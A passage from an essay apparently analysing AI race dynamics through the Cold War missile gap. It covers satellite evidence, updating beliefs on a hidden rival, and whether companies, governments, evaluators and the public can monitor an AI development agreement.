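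Satellite photographs did much to settle the question. According to Military Wiki, a volunteer-written encyclopedia, the new defence secretary, Robert McNamara, and his deputy examined the photographs in January 1961 and saw no Soviet launchers, which were large enough to spot easily. That September, a new intelligence estimate, reprinted by the State Department as *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, made a "sharp downward revision" to between 10 and 25 launchers.

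| When | What the public heard | What officials had in secret |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 | A Soviet missile test and the first satellites | An estimate that the missile programme had extremely high priority |
| 1959–60 | That the Soviet Union had a growing lead | A projection of 140–200 missiles by mid-1961; from spring 1960, evidence of only one site |
| Early 1961 | McNamara's statement that there was no evidence of a large Soviet effort | Satellite photographs with no launchers in them |
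| September 1961 | Not the estimate itself, which was secret | An estimate of 10–25 launchers |

The 1959 projection was more than five times too high even by the revised estimate. Emery-Xu and colleagues put the actual numbers in 1961 at 40 American missiles and four Soviet ones, a gap in the United States' favor.

### Testing the hidden-rival argument

The statement "a hidden rival may be ahead" was reasonable in 1958, and it would have been just as reasonable whether the Soviet Union had four missiles or four hundred. When a rival's progress is hidden, the statement is true even if the rival is unlikely to be ahead. Someone who uses it as a reason not to slow down should be able to give a rough probability and the evidence for it.

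Such a probability should also fall when a good search finds nothing. Suppose an official in 1960 thought there was a 50% chance that the Soviets had a large missile force, and an 80% chance that satellites would photograph it if it existed. If the photographs showed no launchers, the official should have lowered the first estimate to about 17%. These figures are invented, but the real photographs were useful because launchers would have been similarly hard to miss.

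Boasts are poor evidence of a rival's progress. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that Soviet leaders exaggerated because they hoped the United States would give up a race it seemed to be losing. Instead, the United States built faster. AI companies also have reasons to seem further ahead than they are, such as attracting investors, and their rivals might also speed up in response.

Hidden rivals are sometimes ahead. The United States underestimated Soviet progress before the first satellite launch, and President Eisenhower had not made speed a priority for the American satellite programme. In the case of the atomic bomb, the rival was behind. Fear of a German bomb helped drive the American project, and Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that Germany would fail. These cases can't show how often such fears are justified, but they do show that fear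 alone doesn't establish whether a rival is ahead.

The missile gap is weaker evidence that better information brings restraint. The false belief that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles had encouraged an American build-up. American officials knew by late 1961 that they were well ahead, but the build-up continued, and the United States had more than 1,000 ICBMs by 1965. This fits badly with the idea that rivals relax when they learn that they are far apart. Orders already placed, domestic politics or fear of what the Soviet Union would build next could each explain why the build-up continued.

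Judging Soviet missile strength by satellite was also easier than judging an AI developer's strength is. Counting launchers gave a good idea of Soviet strength because a launcher is little use without a missile. Counting data centres is a weaker guide to an AI developer's strength, because a rival with fewer chips could still have the better model. If an American official says that a Chinese developer is secretly ahead, satellite images can make the claim less plausible but can't refute it.

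### Rivals, governments and the public

When people say that AI development is hidden, they may mean hidden from rival developers, from governments or from the public. The results above concern different audiences:

| Result | Whose knowledge matters |
|---|---|
| The limit *L*\* on the monitoring lag | The rival company's |
| The slowest monitoring that rules out an endless race | The rival company's |
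| Armstrong and colleagues' finding that knowledge can add to the danger | The competing teams'; "public" information in their paper means that every team has it |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues' two opposing effects | The competing states' |
| The correction of the missile gap | The American government's first, and the public's later |

None of the models includes the public. An agreement between two AI companies could hold even if the public saw nothing, as long as each company would discover the other's cheating soon enough. It could also fail without the public noticing. To judge whether such an agreement can work, people therefore need to know how well each company can observe the other, and that information is mostly hidden.

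Rivals and governments learn public information no later than the public does, but information given to a government may not reach anyone else. For example, developers send summaries of internal risk to Californian officials, but these don't help OpenAI and Anthropic learn of each other's progress sooner unless the officials tell each company something about the other.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an embedded evaluator such as METR could shorten the lag or remove it. This is plausible only if the rival hears from the evaluator in time. METR published its first risk report about two months after the period it covered, well within the eight-month limit in the example. But no company could learn from the report whether its rivals were speeding up. Evaluators would also need permission to report on the pace of development.

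A government could do the same job by inspecting both companies and telling each only whether the other was keeping the agreement. This would work better for two American companies than for an American and a Chinese one, because both companies would have to trust the inspector. The public would also have to rely on the government's word.

The missile gap shows what can go wrong when voters have to rely on claims that only officials can check. RealClearHistory says the supposed gap influenced the very close 1960 presidential election. The head of the CIA had briefed John F. Kennedy on the conflicting estimates that July, according to Military Wiki, but voters had no comparable briefing before the election.
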